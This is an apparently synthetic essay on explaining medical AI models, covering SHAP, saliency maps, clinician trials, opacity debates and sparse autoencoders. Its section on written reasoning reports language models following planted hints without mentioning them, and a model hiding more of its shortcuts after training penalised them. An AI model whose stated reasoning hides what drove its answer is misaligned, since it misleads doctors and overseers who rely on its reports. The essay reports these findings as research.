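When a simpler model really is less accurate, the difference in patient outcomes may be smaller than the difference in accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a prediction helps only if clinicians interpret it well and act on it, and that clinicians may reject a system they cannot understand. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologists would then judge for themselves. A small loss of accuracy would matter less in such software than in software that decides alone who gets a biopsy.

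Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the regression it replaced, but the hospitals had also adjusted it to their own patients, so some of the improvement may have come from that adjustment and not from the trees. Comparing it with an additive model trained on the same features and adjusted in the same way would show how much accuracy, if any, the hospitals gain by accepting a model that their statisticians cannot follow.

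## Do explanation tools tell clinicians how the model reasoned?

A hospital that keeps an opaque model can add a *post hoc explanation* of each output. A separate method produces this explanation after the output by approximating the model. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model computed, but even a faithful explanation may not help clinicians make better decisions.

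### Four methods, one patient

The pneumonia network with two hidden units gave the 71-year-old, who was breathing fast but not confused, a *z* of −2.4 and a risk of 8.3%. The network uses only three findings, so anyone can check an explanation of this output against the network itself.

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates altered versions of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simpler model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Versions that resemble the patient more closely count for more in the fit. If LIME used only the three versions that differ from the 71-year-old in one finding, it would give confusion a weight of 0.8 and the other two findings 0.7 each. If it counted all eight possible combinations equally, the weights would be 0.85 for confusion and 0.45 for each of the others. Somebody has to choose how much the less similar versions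 count, and a doctor who sees only the weights cannot tell what they chose.

*SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) reports Shapley values, which depend on the reference patient. If the reference has none of the three findings and a total of −3.2, the 71-year-old's total is 0.8 higher, and SHAP divides that difference among the findings. Fast breathing and age get 0.4 each. Confusion gets zero because neither patient is confused, yet the 71-year-old's risk would double to 16.8% if confusion developed. If the reference is instead a confused patient of 65 or over who breathes slowly, the 71-year-old's age gets zero. In practice, the reference is often an average over the training data.

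A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output rises or falls as one pixel changes slightly. For the three findings, the gradient is 0.5 for confusion, 1.0 for fast breathing and 0.75 for age. These rates hold only for tiny changes. Removing fast breathing lowers *z* by 0.7 instead of 1.0, because unit 2 reaches zero partway through. *Grad-CAM*, a popular method in medical imaging, uses gradients from the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarser heatmap.

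A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change to the input that would have changed the result. Suppose the hospital flags every patient with a risk of 5% or more. If the 71-year-old had been taking fewer than 30 breaths a minute, the risk would have been 4.3% and the hospital would not have flagged the patient.

| Method | Confusion | Fast breathing | Age 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, three closest versions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
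| LIME, all eight combinations | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SHAP, against a patient with no findings | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAP, against a confused older patient who breathes slowly | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual | Not mentioned | Its absence would remove the flag | Not mentioned |

All the rows are correct, but they differ because each method measures something different. A doctor who wanted to know which finding mattered most could conclude that it was any of the three. The table also does not show that the effect of fast breathing depends on age and confusion, which is what makes the network hard to read. The counterfactual is true, but it does not show that being under 65 would also have removed the flag.

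### Heatmaps of a network that has learned nothing

Nobody can check a heatmap of a deep network against the full calculation in this way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned.

One test replaced the weights of a network trained on everyday photographs with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a faithful map should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed nearly the same, as did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps that stayed the same looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs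 no training.

Another test trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as though the digit's shape had determined the answer. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a map could not explain how CT scans relate to diagnoses if it stayed the same after the diagnoses were randomly assigned.

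Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the model's layers. By then, the pixels it marked as counting for or against the answer were unrelated to those in the original map. A numerical comparison detected the change, but a person could easily have missed it.

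*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites these experiments as evidence that post hoc methods give reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Some methods do, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, and failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on specially built tasks, including images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so the result depends partly on the images.

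### Chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with a benchmark set by radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). The study covered ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs (Harvard Medical School, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*). Grad-CAM did best, but all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*). Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes. It also located findings less accurately when the network was less confident, which is when a doctor would most want help.

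This comparison measures whether a map marks the disease, not whether it marks what the network used. Some of the Covid-19 networks that Grote describes relied on the position of the patient's shoulders. A faithful map of such a network would highlight the shoulders and score badly against the radiologists. A low score could therefore come from a flaw in the map or in the network. Either way, a doctor who reads the coloured area as the location of the disease will sometimes look in the wrong place.

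Tests that measure the network's own response don't settle which saliency method is most faithful, because the answer differs from study to study. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, researchers kept only the highlighted parts of chest X-rays and measured how far the network's prediction recovered. A variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735, a random selection of the image scored 0.683, and Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than chance. The researchers, however, judged Grad-CAM's maps by eye to be among the more focused and understandable, and they advise caution in using the measure.

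### What the numbers cannot reveal

Some of these difficulties might disappear with better software. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that better software cannot remove. It applies to any method with two properties:

- *Completeness* means that the values add up to the gap between the patient's output and the reference, as 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8.
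- *Linearity* means that if a model only adds separate effects together, each feature's value depends on that feature's effect alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which is one reason people trust them. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, using these methods' values to answer some basic questions can be no better than guessing. Users cannot in general tell from the values whether raising a measurement would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to that measurement at all.

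Two models can give a feature the same SHAP value even if they respond differently to changes in it. Suppose two models predict risk from temperature alone, with 37°C as the reference, and both add 0.5 to *z* at 39°C. In one model, *z* rises steadily with temperature, while in the other it peaks at 38°C and is falling by 39°C. Completeness requires the SHAP values to sum to the total change in *z* from the reference, so temperature, as the only feature, has a SHAP value of 0.5 in both models. If the patient's temperature rose further, the predicted risk would increase under the first model and decrease under the second.

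Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's survival result. The zero for confusion in the pneumonia network shows why this conclusion does not follow.

The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee across a whole family of models, so SHAP may still be a good guide to a particular one, and it is reliable for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets of tables and images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For the 71-year-old, entering "confused" and reading the result, 16.8%, would answer the question SHAP left open. This is harder with an X-ray, where no single input corresponds to a sign such as an enlarged heart.

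Rankings of features have a further problem when the features are correlated. Urea and creatinine, for example, tend to rise together in the blood when the kidneys fail, so one model may rely more on urea and another, equally accurate, more on creatinine. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to differ between them, which means it isn't stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (leaving no pair undecided). When a hospital retrains a model, the "most important" blood test may therefore change even if the model is no more accurate.

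### Does an approximation have to mislead?

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because it would then be equal to the model and the hospital could use it instead. This is a good argument against a simple model standing in for the whole of a complex one, but it is weaker against explanations that describe only part of what the model does. For example, the counterfactual about breathing rate is exactly true of the pneumonia network and much shorter than the network, though a doctor might mistake it for the full account.

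Other critics think post hoc explanations produce a false sense of understanding. Boris Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold" because they offer rationalisations that satisfy a user's wish to question the model without helping the user understand it. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues add that knowing how a model reached an output does not show that the output is right. Rudin objects that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". A map looks the same whether a highlighted patch of lung mattered for its texture, brightness or outline.

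Hatherley and colleagues made similar criticisms in 2023, writing that highlighting part of a breast scan gives a doctor little reason to accept a high-risk classification, particularly if the doctor disagrees with it. But two years later, Hatherley and different co-authors defended post hoc explanations. They accept that these are approximations, but argue that the explanations can still give *functional understanding*, which includes being able to predict how the output would change if the input changed. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to do this. They also point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and, like Lipton, that human experts' stated reasons often do not match how they reached a judgement.

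The comparison with science is incomplete, because a physicist who ignores air resistance knows roughly when it will matter, whereas a doctor looking at a SHAP chart usually doesn't know where it differs from the model. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to functional understanding, because SHAP values cannot guarantee that a doctor will correctly predict the effect of a changed input. Wang and Yin's finding can still be correct for the models they used, but a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own model by showing doctors the explanations and asking them to predict the output when a patient's data are changed.

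Hatherley and colleagues also make the more practical claim that explanations can improve the decisions of doctors who work with AI. Randomised experiments have tested this claim.

### Experiments with clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest such studies in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients in acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, then six more with AI predictions, shown either with or without heatmaps. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of the six. One such model, described by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave patients aged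 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles and 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. Participants saw either a plain prediction with the model's confidence, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a separate language model, wrote the written explanations by giving reasons for whatever answer the classifier had given, so they did not record the classifier's computation.

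| Study and participants | Measure | With explanation | Prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians (heatmap) | Change in accuracy, standard model | +4.4 points | +2.9 points |
| | Change in accuracy, biased model | −9.1 points | −11.3 points |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists (heatmap) | Followed the AI when it was right | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| | Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 50.8% | 57.7% |
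| Xu and colleagues, public (written explanation) | Change in accuracy, AI right | +13.4 points | +8.6 points |
| | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | −21.1 points | −14.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues, primary care doctors (written explanation) | Change in accuracy overall | +17.7 points | +25.8 points |

In Jabbour's experiment, the heatmaps showed the fault. For the model biased by age, they highlighted signs of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who understood this could have ignored the prediction, but accuracy still fell well below the unaided level of 73%. It fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with heatmaps making accuracy 2.7 points worse or 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The experiment does show that a heatmap can expose a model's mistake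 without helping the people who look at it. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

The radiologists gained more from the heatmaps, which raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on X-rays with and without lesions) from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with and without heatmaps both caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% to 23% of the X-rays without lesions. The heatmaps did not slow the radiologists down.

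Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner's conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Factory workers in a parallel experiment on faulty circuit boards did overrule more of the wrong predictions with heatmaps (96.9%) than without (86.4%), but the radiologists overruled fewer. The radiologists' difference may be due to chance, because the AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. Even so, their results don't support the idea that heatmaps help doctors catch errors. With heatmaps, the radiologists agreed with the AI more often overall, which helped them because it was usually right.

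Members of the public showed the same pattern, with larger changes in accuracy. Written explanations made them more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and they tended to trust the explanations even when dermatologists had rated them poor. The researchers suggest that people accept fluent prose more easily than a heatmap, which they have to interpret.

The primary care doctors benefited most from a plain prediction, though its advantage over the written explanation was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly lowered their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, with some support from the finding that medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task. Another explanation is that the doctors had little accuracy to lose, since without help they had named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases.

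Deference also depended on whether doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own. In the group with written explanations, the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points when they saw its answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Hatherley and colleagues recommend asking doctors to commit to a judgement first, as one of several ways to limit overreliance, and this result modestly supports that.

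*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a wider 2026 review, also found mixed results for explanations, although AI assistance itself had a much better record. Of 87 studies comparing people alone with people assisted by AI, 76 reported positive results. Displays of explanations or uncertainty featured in 53 studies and had both good and bad effects.

### Reasoning that the model writes itself

A language model can produce an explanation of its answer to a medical question without an extra tool, by writing out a *chain of thought*, a series of steps that leads to the answer. Unlike GPT-4V's accounts of the skin classifier, this text comes from the same model that gives the answer, and it reads like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers can test whether the text is such a record by changing something and checking whether the text and the answer change too.

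*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each step of the written reasoning had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

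That result is weaker evidence than it looks. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which all point to the same rare syndrome. A model that used all three clues could still reach the right answer after losing one. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

In their other main test, they added a false hint to each question, such as a statement that the correct answer was option B. The models chose the suggested answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points from a baseline of 86% to 92%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but followed it just as often. Most of the explanations therefore left out the hint that had changed the model's answer.

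Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined 14 models, most of them small and openly available. They altered clinical details in exam questions, such as changing "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". One model still explained how to prevent the acute form and gave the same answer as before. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the written reasoning nor the answer.

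Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. The evidence of unfaithfulness is that the text did not mention the new detail, but a careful doctor might also leave out a detail that makes no difference, so the figure for unfaithfulness probably overstates the problem. Two other results are stronger evidence: the models' accuracy stayed about the same when their written steps were corrupted and when they were asked to answer without reasoning. For these models and questions, the text seems to have contributed little to the answer, though larger models on harder problems may depend on it more.

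Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that a model left 36.4% of the shortcuts it took unmentioned, up from 11.2%, after a training run accidentally penalised its written reasoning for shortcuts.

A doctor can still use written reasoning that did not produce the model's answer. If the text states that a certain drug prevents mountain sickness, the doctor can look this up, which is impossible with a coloured patch on an X-ray. The doctor can then judge the written steps as an argument for the answer. But checking the medical claims would not reveal that a model had chosen option B because somebody told it to.

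## Is the mismatch permanent?

Explanation tools leave the model unchanged, so even perfect ones would not remove the mismatch. The mismatch would end only if somebody found a description of the model that people can use, or people learned the concepts the model uses. Several philosophers have described opacity in ways that seem to rule out both.

### Impossible for whom?

Most of them start from a definition that concerned computer simulations, such as models of the weather. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters for judging its result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if it is impossible, "given the nature of [the person]", for the person to know all those elements.

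Both definitions depend on who the knower is, but only the weaker one also depends on the time. The pneumonia regression is opaque to a doctor who has not seen its weights, but stops being opaque once the doctor sees them. If every one of the mole classifier's four billion multiplications matters, the classifier is essentially opaque to all humans, because nobody lives long enough to go through them all.

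Some of the multiplications probably don't matter. Humphreys accepts that relevance varies, since one mathematician may think a step in a proof is important and another may think it too trivial to write down. A computer that averages four billion numbers also takes more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, but nobody finds an average mysterious, because one sentence can describe all the additions. A long computation is therefore essentially opaque only if no shorter account covers what matters. Nobody has such an account of the mole classifier today, but that doesn't show that one is impossible.

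Humphreys concedes as much in a reply to two critics, who had discussed equations that computers have to solve numerically, in many small steps, such as those for a pendulum hanging from another pendulum. If mathematicians found a direct solution to a model that is intractable now, he writes, the opacity "would disappear". People would have less to follow, though their memory and speed would be unchanged. The two-feature support vector machine is a small example, since a single chart can replace its formula.

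Later writers often turn this into a flat impossibility. Duede restates Humphreys's idea without the version that depends on time, and adds that nobody can know which rule a deep network follows because the rule developed by itself during training. That conclusion does not follow. Nobody designed the heart either, yet William Harvey worked out in the 17th century that it pumps blood around the body. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* counts some systems as opaque "in principle" because the mathematics behind them "may not (yet) be known", which is a gap that research might fill.

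Two milder definitions of opacity do not imply that a model will stay opaque. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) quote both in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. The philosopher Eric Winsberg says only that modellers do "not always" fully understand why a climate model succeeds or fails, and Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz say that people cannot follow a network's computations "within reasonable time".

### Representations without familiar names

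Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, observe that some features of a model's representations "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and ask whether some of these representations are "permanently unknowable". The passage, as quoted by Ratti (2026) in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, does not answer the question.

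Which concepts are familiar depends on the people and the time. Before the electrocardiograph, no doctor had the concept of ST elevation, a raised segment in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate a heart attack. Medical students now learn it from examples. A feature that matches no existing concept may be impossible for people to learn, or they may just not have learned it yet.

According to Ratti, Humphreys was pessimistic about deep networks in particular because their representations are *implicit*, so somebody has to infer what they refer to, and *distributed*, with each feature spread over many units. Humphreys wrote that the methods for making this inference were often unknown. That describes the state of research at the time, and researchers have since developed such methods. Ratti also thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, but mainly because scientists can check a tumour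 classifier's outputs against laboratory measurements. Such checks might make the network usable without making its representations easier to understand.

*ANNs and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. It finds only weak evidence that single units represent the human concepts, because a unit that supposedly represents a concept is often only weakly active when the concept is present.

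### Deep opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, makes the strongest claim of permanence. He defines *deep opacity* as opacity that even the best expert "cannot possibly" remove. His subject is data protection rather than deep networks, and his argument is about what a set of data might reveal. Analysts can know what one method extracts from the data, but not what future methods will extract or what combining the data with another set will reveal.

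For example, a hospital that shared chest X-rays with researchers in 2015 could not have known that neural networks would later recognise patients' race in them, however carefully it checked the images with the methods available then.

Müller himself describes an exception to this "never". In *differential privacy*, an organisation adds random noise to its data or to the answers it gives out. In one simple version, each person who fills in a survey tosses a coin, and those who get heads answer at random. The totals remain useful, but nobody can be sure of any one person's true answer, and the mathematical guarantee also covers methods of analysis that do not exist yet.

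Deep opacity has little to do with the mismatch. For example, a doctor can retrace the pneumonia regression in a minute, but the records behind it might still reveal things nobody suspects. Müller's "standard" black-box opacity is much closer to the mismatch, because it concerns what experts can find out about a trained system. He describes it inconsistently, once as a limit on what experts can know "even after research" and once as something an expert "can overcome".

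| Claim | What it depends on | Does it establish "never"? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can follow every step (Humphreys) | Human speed and memory | Yes for the full list of steps, no for a shorter account |
| Some representations match no familiar concept (Alvarado and Humphreys) | The model's features and people's present vocabulary | No |
| Nobody wrote the network's rule (Duede) | How the model came about | No |
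| The mathematics is not yet known (*Practical Judgment*) | The state of research | No |
| Nobody can know all that data might reveal (Müller) | The data and future methods | Mostly, but not about the model |

The human limits are probably permanent for an unaided reader, but researchers can investigate whether a given model has to exceed them. They have tried to narrow the gap between models and readers from both sides.

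### Making a model go through medical concepts

The most direct approach is to choose the concepts before training. In a *concept bottleneck*, a network scores an image on each concept in a list drawn up by experts. A second model, usually a simple one, then calculates the output from those scores alone.

Suppose a mole classifier scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for an irregular border and for uneven colour. A logistic regression gives the border a weight of 2 and the colour a weight of 1.5, with a constant of −3. For a mole that scores 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 1.8 + 1.2 − 3 = 0, which is a 50% probability of melanoma. A dermatologist who sees that the uneven colour is only a shadow can set that score to 0, which lowers the total to −1.2 and the probability to 23%. None of the explanation tools in the previous section allowed such a correction.

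Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020, tested the design on knee X-rays. Their model graded arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and was about as accurate as an ordinary network. Replacing just two predicted concepts with the values radiologists recorded reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

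In 2025, Mittmann and colleagues ran a larger medical test with a similar model for prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by the shapes its glands form, which they sort into *Gleason patterns* numbered from 3 to 5, with 5 the most aggressive. The team asked 54 pathologists to mark specific structures in 1,015 tissue samples, then trained a network to find those structures, which determine the pattern. The network's maps overlapped with the pathologists' patterns slightly better than those of a network trained directly on the patterns (0.713 against 0.691, where 1 is perfect), so building in the concepts did not reduce accuracy here.

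As with prototype networks, only the last step is readable, and the score for an "irregular border" might partly depend on a surgeon's ink mark. The scores can also carry information about features that aren't on the list of concepts. If developers train both parts together, the network could learn to give 0.90 to one kind of irregular border and 0.93 to another, and the second part could use that difference in its prediction. Preventing this can reduce accuracy when the listed concepts leave out something useful.

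### Finding concepts that are already there

A *sparse autoencoder* is designed to undo an existing network's superposition, the storage of more patterns than the network has units. The earlier invented example stored three patterns in two units: fluid around the lung as (1, 0), a pacemaker as (−0.5, 0.87) and a rib fracture as (−0.5, −0.87). In a real network nobody knows these numbers, so the autoencoder has to find them from many images.

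The *encoder* turns the values of the units into a longer list of features, most of which have to be zero for any one image. The *decoder* then multiplies each feature by its own set of numbers and adds the results to rebuild the original values. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt values match the originals while keeping few features active. In this example, training would ideally arrive at the three pairs above.

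| Image | Units A and B | Fluid | Pacemaker | Fracture | Rebuilt A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker only | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5, 0.87 |
| Fluid and pacemaker | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25, 0.44 |

The copy is perfect when only the pacemaker pattern is present. When both patterns are present, the squared error is about a quarter of the squared size of the original values, so the description omits part of what the network computed.

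The features come without names. A researcher has to look at the images that activate a feature most strongly, propose a name, and test on other images whether the name predicts when the feature will be active.

### How many features have names?

Recent medical studies have done this on a large scale. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) examines prostate biopsies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) analyses two networks on 909,873 CT and MRI images. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studies MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports.

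| Study | Features | Successfully named | Who checked the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | 2,048 | 69 | Pathologists, through outlines they had drawn |
| Wesp and colleagues | 8,192 for each network | 83 and 70 of the 100 most promising | A language model, choosing among five names |
| Bouzid and colleagues | 16,384 | 288 | A language model, predicting when the feature is active |

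The numbers are not directly comparable because the checks differ so much in strictness. Bouzid and colleagues, unusually, tried to name nearly every feature. For each one, GPT-4o read 50 examples, wrote a description and then used it to predict activity in up to 200 others. Only 1.8% of the features scored above 0.75 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The high-scoring features included a twisted or calcified aorta, the placement of chest tubes, and the use of the word "however" to introduce a possible problem. GPT-4o saw only the text and never the X-rays, so it could easily have missed features that depend on the image. A better procedure might therefore name some of the 46%.

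Wesp and colleagues had a language model describe only the 100 most coherent features of each network. Guessing would have identified 20 of the 100 correctly. The scans they used showed normal anatomy, so the descriptions cover body parts, types of scan and patients' characteristics, but no diseases.

They also measured what a short description loses. With only ten features, one network's score for recognising anatomy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, fell from about 91% to 80%, which is 87.8% of the original score. Guessing gives 50%, so the ten features kept roughly 73% of that network's advantage over guessing, and about 61% of the other network's. A person can consider ten features one at a time, but for these networks they recognise anatomy less well than the original.

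Automatic names can also be too vague to help. In *MedSAE* (2025), the two best-scoring features for chest X-rays are named "Normal adult chest radiograph" and a slightly longer description of a normal chest X-ray. A radiologist would learn almost nothing from either, and *MedSAE* concludes that medical experts still need to check the results. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) compared features with areas marked on mammograms and found that they often matched, but also found several confounding factors that influenced the model. For pathology, *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) looks for features that track a cell type, without relying on human labels.

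### Does the model use the named features?

A name can fit a feature perfectly even if the feature has no effect on the output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes.

Zafeiriou and colleagues did this most thoroughly. They divided tissue into squares about 0.03 mm wide and trained an autoencoder on a large pathology network's description of each square. They then adjusted it on samples in which panels of three pathologists had outlined structures such as *cribriform* glands, which have holes like a sieve. This linked 69 features to six structures. Given one square with a structure and one without, the named features distinguished them correctly 95% of the time for cords of tumour cells and 90% for cribriform glands, but only 72% for areas of dead cells inside a tumour.

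A grading network then used all 2,048 features to assign Gleason patterns. When the team set the named features for a pattern to zero, the grading network assigned that pattern much less often:

| Pattern | Change after removing its named features | Change after removing equally active unnamed features (20 random sets) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

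These figures come from 100 slides. Deleting any part of a network's input might disrupt it, but deleting most of the random sets had little effect. The grading network therefore depends on the named features. For pattern 4 it also depends on something else, since nearly half of its decisions did not change when those features were removed. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest this is because pattern 4 is the broadest of the patterns and one of its structures was too rare in their data to be named.

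The sparse features lose little accuracy. A grading network that used them drew slightly worse outlines than one that used the original values (an overlap of 0.728 against 0.742), but its grades for whole biopsies agreed better with the official grades. It was also better at outlining patterns 4 and 5 on biopsies from another hospital.

This is less of a translation than it first appears, because the adjustment pushed the features towards the pathologists' outlines. Some of the concepts may therefore have come from the pathologists rather than the original network. Some names also fit loosely. Of the 12 features assigned to solid groups of tumour cells, only three responded to solid groups more strongly than to any other structure.

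In the X-ray model, changing a feature worked much less well. Bouzid and colleagues strengthened one named feature at a time while the model wrote its report. Even with the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. More often, unrelated findings changed. When they strengthened a feature for notifying somebody by telephone, the model added a collapsed lung and fluid on the other side of the chest to one report. The experiment cannot show whether the names are wrong, the features mix several things together, or the method of strengthening them is too crude.

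### Tracing one diagnosis

Naming features does not show how they lead to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which much stronger models have since replaced. They swapped parts of the model for a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For each question, they then drew a graph whose arrows showed how strongly one active feature contributed to another.

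One question described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Claude had to choose one other symptom for a doctor to ask about, and it suggested disturbed vision. The obvious worry in such a patient is *pre-eclampsia*, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the question did not mention it and Claude could answer without mentioning it.

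The graph nevertheless contained features for pre-eclampsia. Features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the other findings fed into them, and they fed into features for further signs of the disease, including disturbed vision. Weaker features represented competing diagnoses such as gallbladder disease. When the team suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested a symptom that fitted other diagnoses better. A doctor would recognise this route from findings to suspected disease to the next question, and the effect of the suppression is evidence that Claude actually followed it.

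Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They also describe the substitute, which does not behave exactly like the model, and they do not explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. Anthropic added that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a question of only tens of words. One well-understood answer about pre-eclampsia does not show that Claude reasons in the same way about the next patient.

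### A feature that pathologists learned

All of these methods look for concepts that doctors already have. The gap can also close if doctors learn a new concept.

In 2021, Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues at Google trained a deep network to predict survival from slides of colorectal cancer, using 3,652 cases. When one patient died of the cancer within five years and another did not, the network gave the first patient the higher risk score about 70% of the time. Standard findings such as the tumour's stage and grade accounted for only 18% of the variation in its scores.

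To find out what accounted for the rest, the team used a separate network to group small pieces of the slides by appearance. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation. The group most strongly linked to high risk showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. People asked to identify pieces from this group were right 87% to 95.5% of the time.

Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues (2023) then asked whether pathologists could use the feature without the network. Two pathologists examined samples from 258 patients in Italy by eye and scored the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. Patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of patients at the same stage without it, and the ratio was 1.87 when it was widespread. The pathologists agreed on whether it was widespread in 90% of cases, but they would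 often have agreed by chance because most patients did not have widespread clusters. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

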